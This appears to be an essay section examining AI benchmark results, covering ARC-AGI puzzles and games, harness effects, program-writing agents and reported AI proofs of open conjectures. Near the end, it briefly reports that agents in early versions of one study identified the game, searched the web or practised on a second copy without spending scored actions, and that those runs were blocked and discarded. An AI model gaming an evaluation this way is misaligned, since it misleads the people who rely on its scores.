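OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s that no one had solved. A model that could only repeat familiar solutions couldn't have done this. The conjecture concerns networks, such as road maps, that stay connected when any single road closes. It says that one can always choose a set of round trips that together use every road exactly twice.

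In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with many consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) adds that the proof extends to the generalised hypothesis and that its arguments have a formal version that a computer can check. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also mentions a proof by OpenAI about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves under an external force.

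No model could have copied these proofs from its training data, because they didn't exist yet. This rules out the simplest suspicion, that models look up answers. The proofs also show that a model trained on ordinary text can reach unusual conclusions, since reinforcement learning and search can find sequences of steps that are very unlikely in any text.

The proofs don't show that the models needed anything besides statistical learning to choose their steps. A new proof can combine known methods in an order nobody had tried, and a system that has learned which methods tend to work together is well suited to finding it. Claude also can't take all the credit for the Riemann hypothesis, because it worked with Alpöge, who is a mathematician.

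Mathematics is also unusually well covered in training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a competition for AI systems, concluded that models reasoned well only in areas their training had covered. A model's proof of a famous theorem is consistent with that conclusion, however hard the theorem was to prove. A better test would use problems from an area missing from the model's training data.

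### Puzzles that resist memorisation

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles for this purpose in 2019. Case and Danger explain the format in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The solver sees two to six pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. For example, every blue shape might slide to the nearest wall. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and "same or different". Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, usually combine two or more rules. People spend a median of 2.3 minutes on an attempt.

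The listening task has the same structure, with strings in place of grids. But in ARC, a learner can't know beforehand that repetition is what matters.

Hiding the test puzzles prevents a model from memorising their answers but not from learning their format. In its analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, described a model that was given grids of digits and referred to the digits by the correct ARC colours, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or its colours. The model's training data evidently included many such puzzles.

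ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses small video games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. The Decoder, a news site, reported at the launch that people had solved all 135 games and that the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had scored 0.37%.

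ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often identified correctly what a single action did but were wrong about how the whole game worked. Sometimes they mistook a game for a familiar one, or completed a level without learning a rule that would help them with the next. We would expect these mistakes from a player who knows a lot about other games but has little ability to learn a new one.

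That changed within months. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games that aren't public. It played through a harness, which is software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. This was ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. With another harness, which preserved its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% and took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

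Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. It also scored higher when it reasoned more. With the same weights, it scored 38.6% in the standard harness at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. The extra reasoning evidently helped it get much more out of what it observed in the game, though it wasn't pure deduction because it also drew on those observations.

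Faisal reports that by December the best standard score was 81.2%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. He also gives the results of the year's prize competition, where systems had to run offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen's system won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on hidden puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

### The same weights with and without programs

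Several of the best systems write programs. In Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), separate copies of an open model each write a program that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, and test it on the examples. Another copy inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model tests its guesses with short sequences of actions and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. On the public leaderboards, the system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize gave an earlier award to a small open model that played the games by writing and running Python.

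The clearest evidence that such methods matter comes from changing them while keeping the model the same. GPT-5.6 Sol has played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in several set-ups:

| Set-up | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| Keeps its earlier reasoning | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Writes and tests a program of the game, with long-term memory | 85.1% | *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* |
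| Keeps a written description of the game and can run code | 92.3% to 96.0% | Rodionov |
| Also writes a program of the game and checks it against past moves | 98.8% to 99.0% | Rodionov |

The weights were identical throughout, so training can't explain the differences. But the first three set-ups allowed different amounts of computation, as *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) acknowledges, and they differed in many ways besides the use of programs. In the same paper's experiment with the older GPT-5.5, replacing the long-term memory with ordinary files lowered the score from 50.2% to 38.4%, though the model still wrote programs.

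Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification...*, separated the components more carefully. His earlier system had combined several of them, so nobody could tell which ones helped. The new study used four versions of the agent. The first kept a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. The third was regularly asked to simplify the program by replacing special cases with general rules. The fourth also had to replay every recorded move in its program and reproduce each screen exactly.

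Requiring a program didn't reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the agent with the written description scored 72.5% at the higher setting and 58.9% at the lower one, while the agent with the program scored 69.7% and 51.2%. Requests to simplify raised the score in three of four comparisons, as we would expect if simpler rules generalise better. They lowered it only with the weaker model, GPT-5.4, at its lower setting, perhaps because the model was rearranging a program that wasn't yet correct. At the higher setting, GPT-5.4's score rose from 44.7% to 53.1%.

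The version that checked its program came first in every comparison, though once by only 0.6 points, and it used about two to three times as much computing as the version with the description. It also came with ready-made templates and tools, so checking may not account for all of its advantage. All four versions could write and run code at any time, so the experiment doesn't show that models can do without programs. It does suggest that a program is most useful when something tests it against what happened.

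That is close to Popper's account of learning, and the requests to simplify add the Bayesian preference for simple hypotheses. The finished program is a set of rules over variables, and the model produced it without any change to its weights.

### A solver without a neural network

Case and Danger wanted to find out how much a program could do without a neural network. Their solver, AlexNot, searches for short programs that fit the examples and builds them from basic operations, as Yang and Piantadosi's language learner does. Simple pattern-matchers for ideas such as movement guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each.

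This is far below the scores of current language models, but AlexNot had no training. It learned about each puzzle only from the handful of examples in that puzzle, and its designers supplied the rest, including the basic operations and the pattern-matchers. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural network that had won the previous year's contest, the combination scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, so the two methods seem to solve somewhat different puzzles.

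Small neural networks trained only on puzzles can also solve some ARC puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, using the training puzzles and the worked examples in the test puzzles. It solved 44% of the older ARC puzzles but only 7% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones. By December a network of 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Solving some of these puzzles therefore requires neither built-in concepts nor training on vast amounts of text, though the best systems so far have had at least one of them.

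### What scores can reveal about learning

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning, so losing that reasoning had caused much of its failure. Luck also affects scores. On one game, Rodionov's agent with the checked program scored 85.9% with GPT-5.5 at its lower setting but only 4.8% at its higher one.

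A high score on hidden puzzles shows that a system didn't just remember the answers, as long as nothing leaked, which can be hard to ensure. In early versions of Rodionov's set-up, agents could identify the game they were playing, search the web, or start a second copy of the game and practise without using up scored actions. He blocked these options and discarded those results. But his games were public and older than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model may have learned about them in training. Its near-perfect scores are therefore weaker evidence than Astra's scores on games that weren't public.

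Even a perfect score on puzzles wouldn't show how a system learned to solve them. AlexNot and GPT-6 Astra both use explicit rules to describe an unfamiliar puzzle or game. AlexNot's designers gave it operations for building rules, while Astra's ability came largely from training on data, including a great deal of human reasoning and computer code. Researchers could find out how much Astra's ability depends on that code by training a similar model without it and testing both on the same hidden games.
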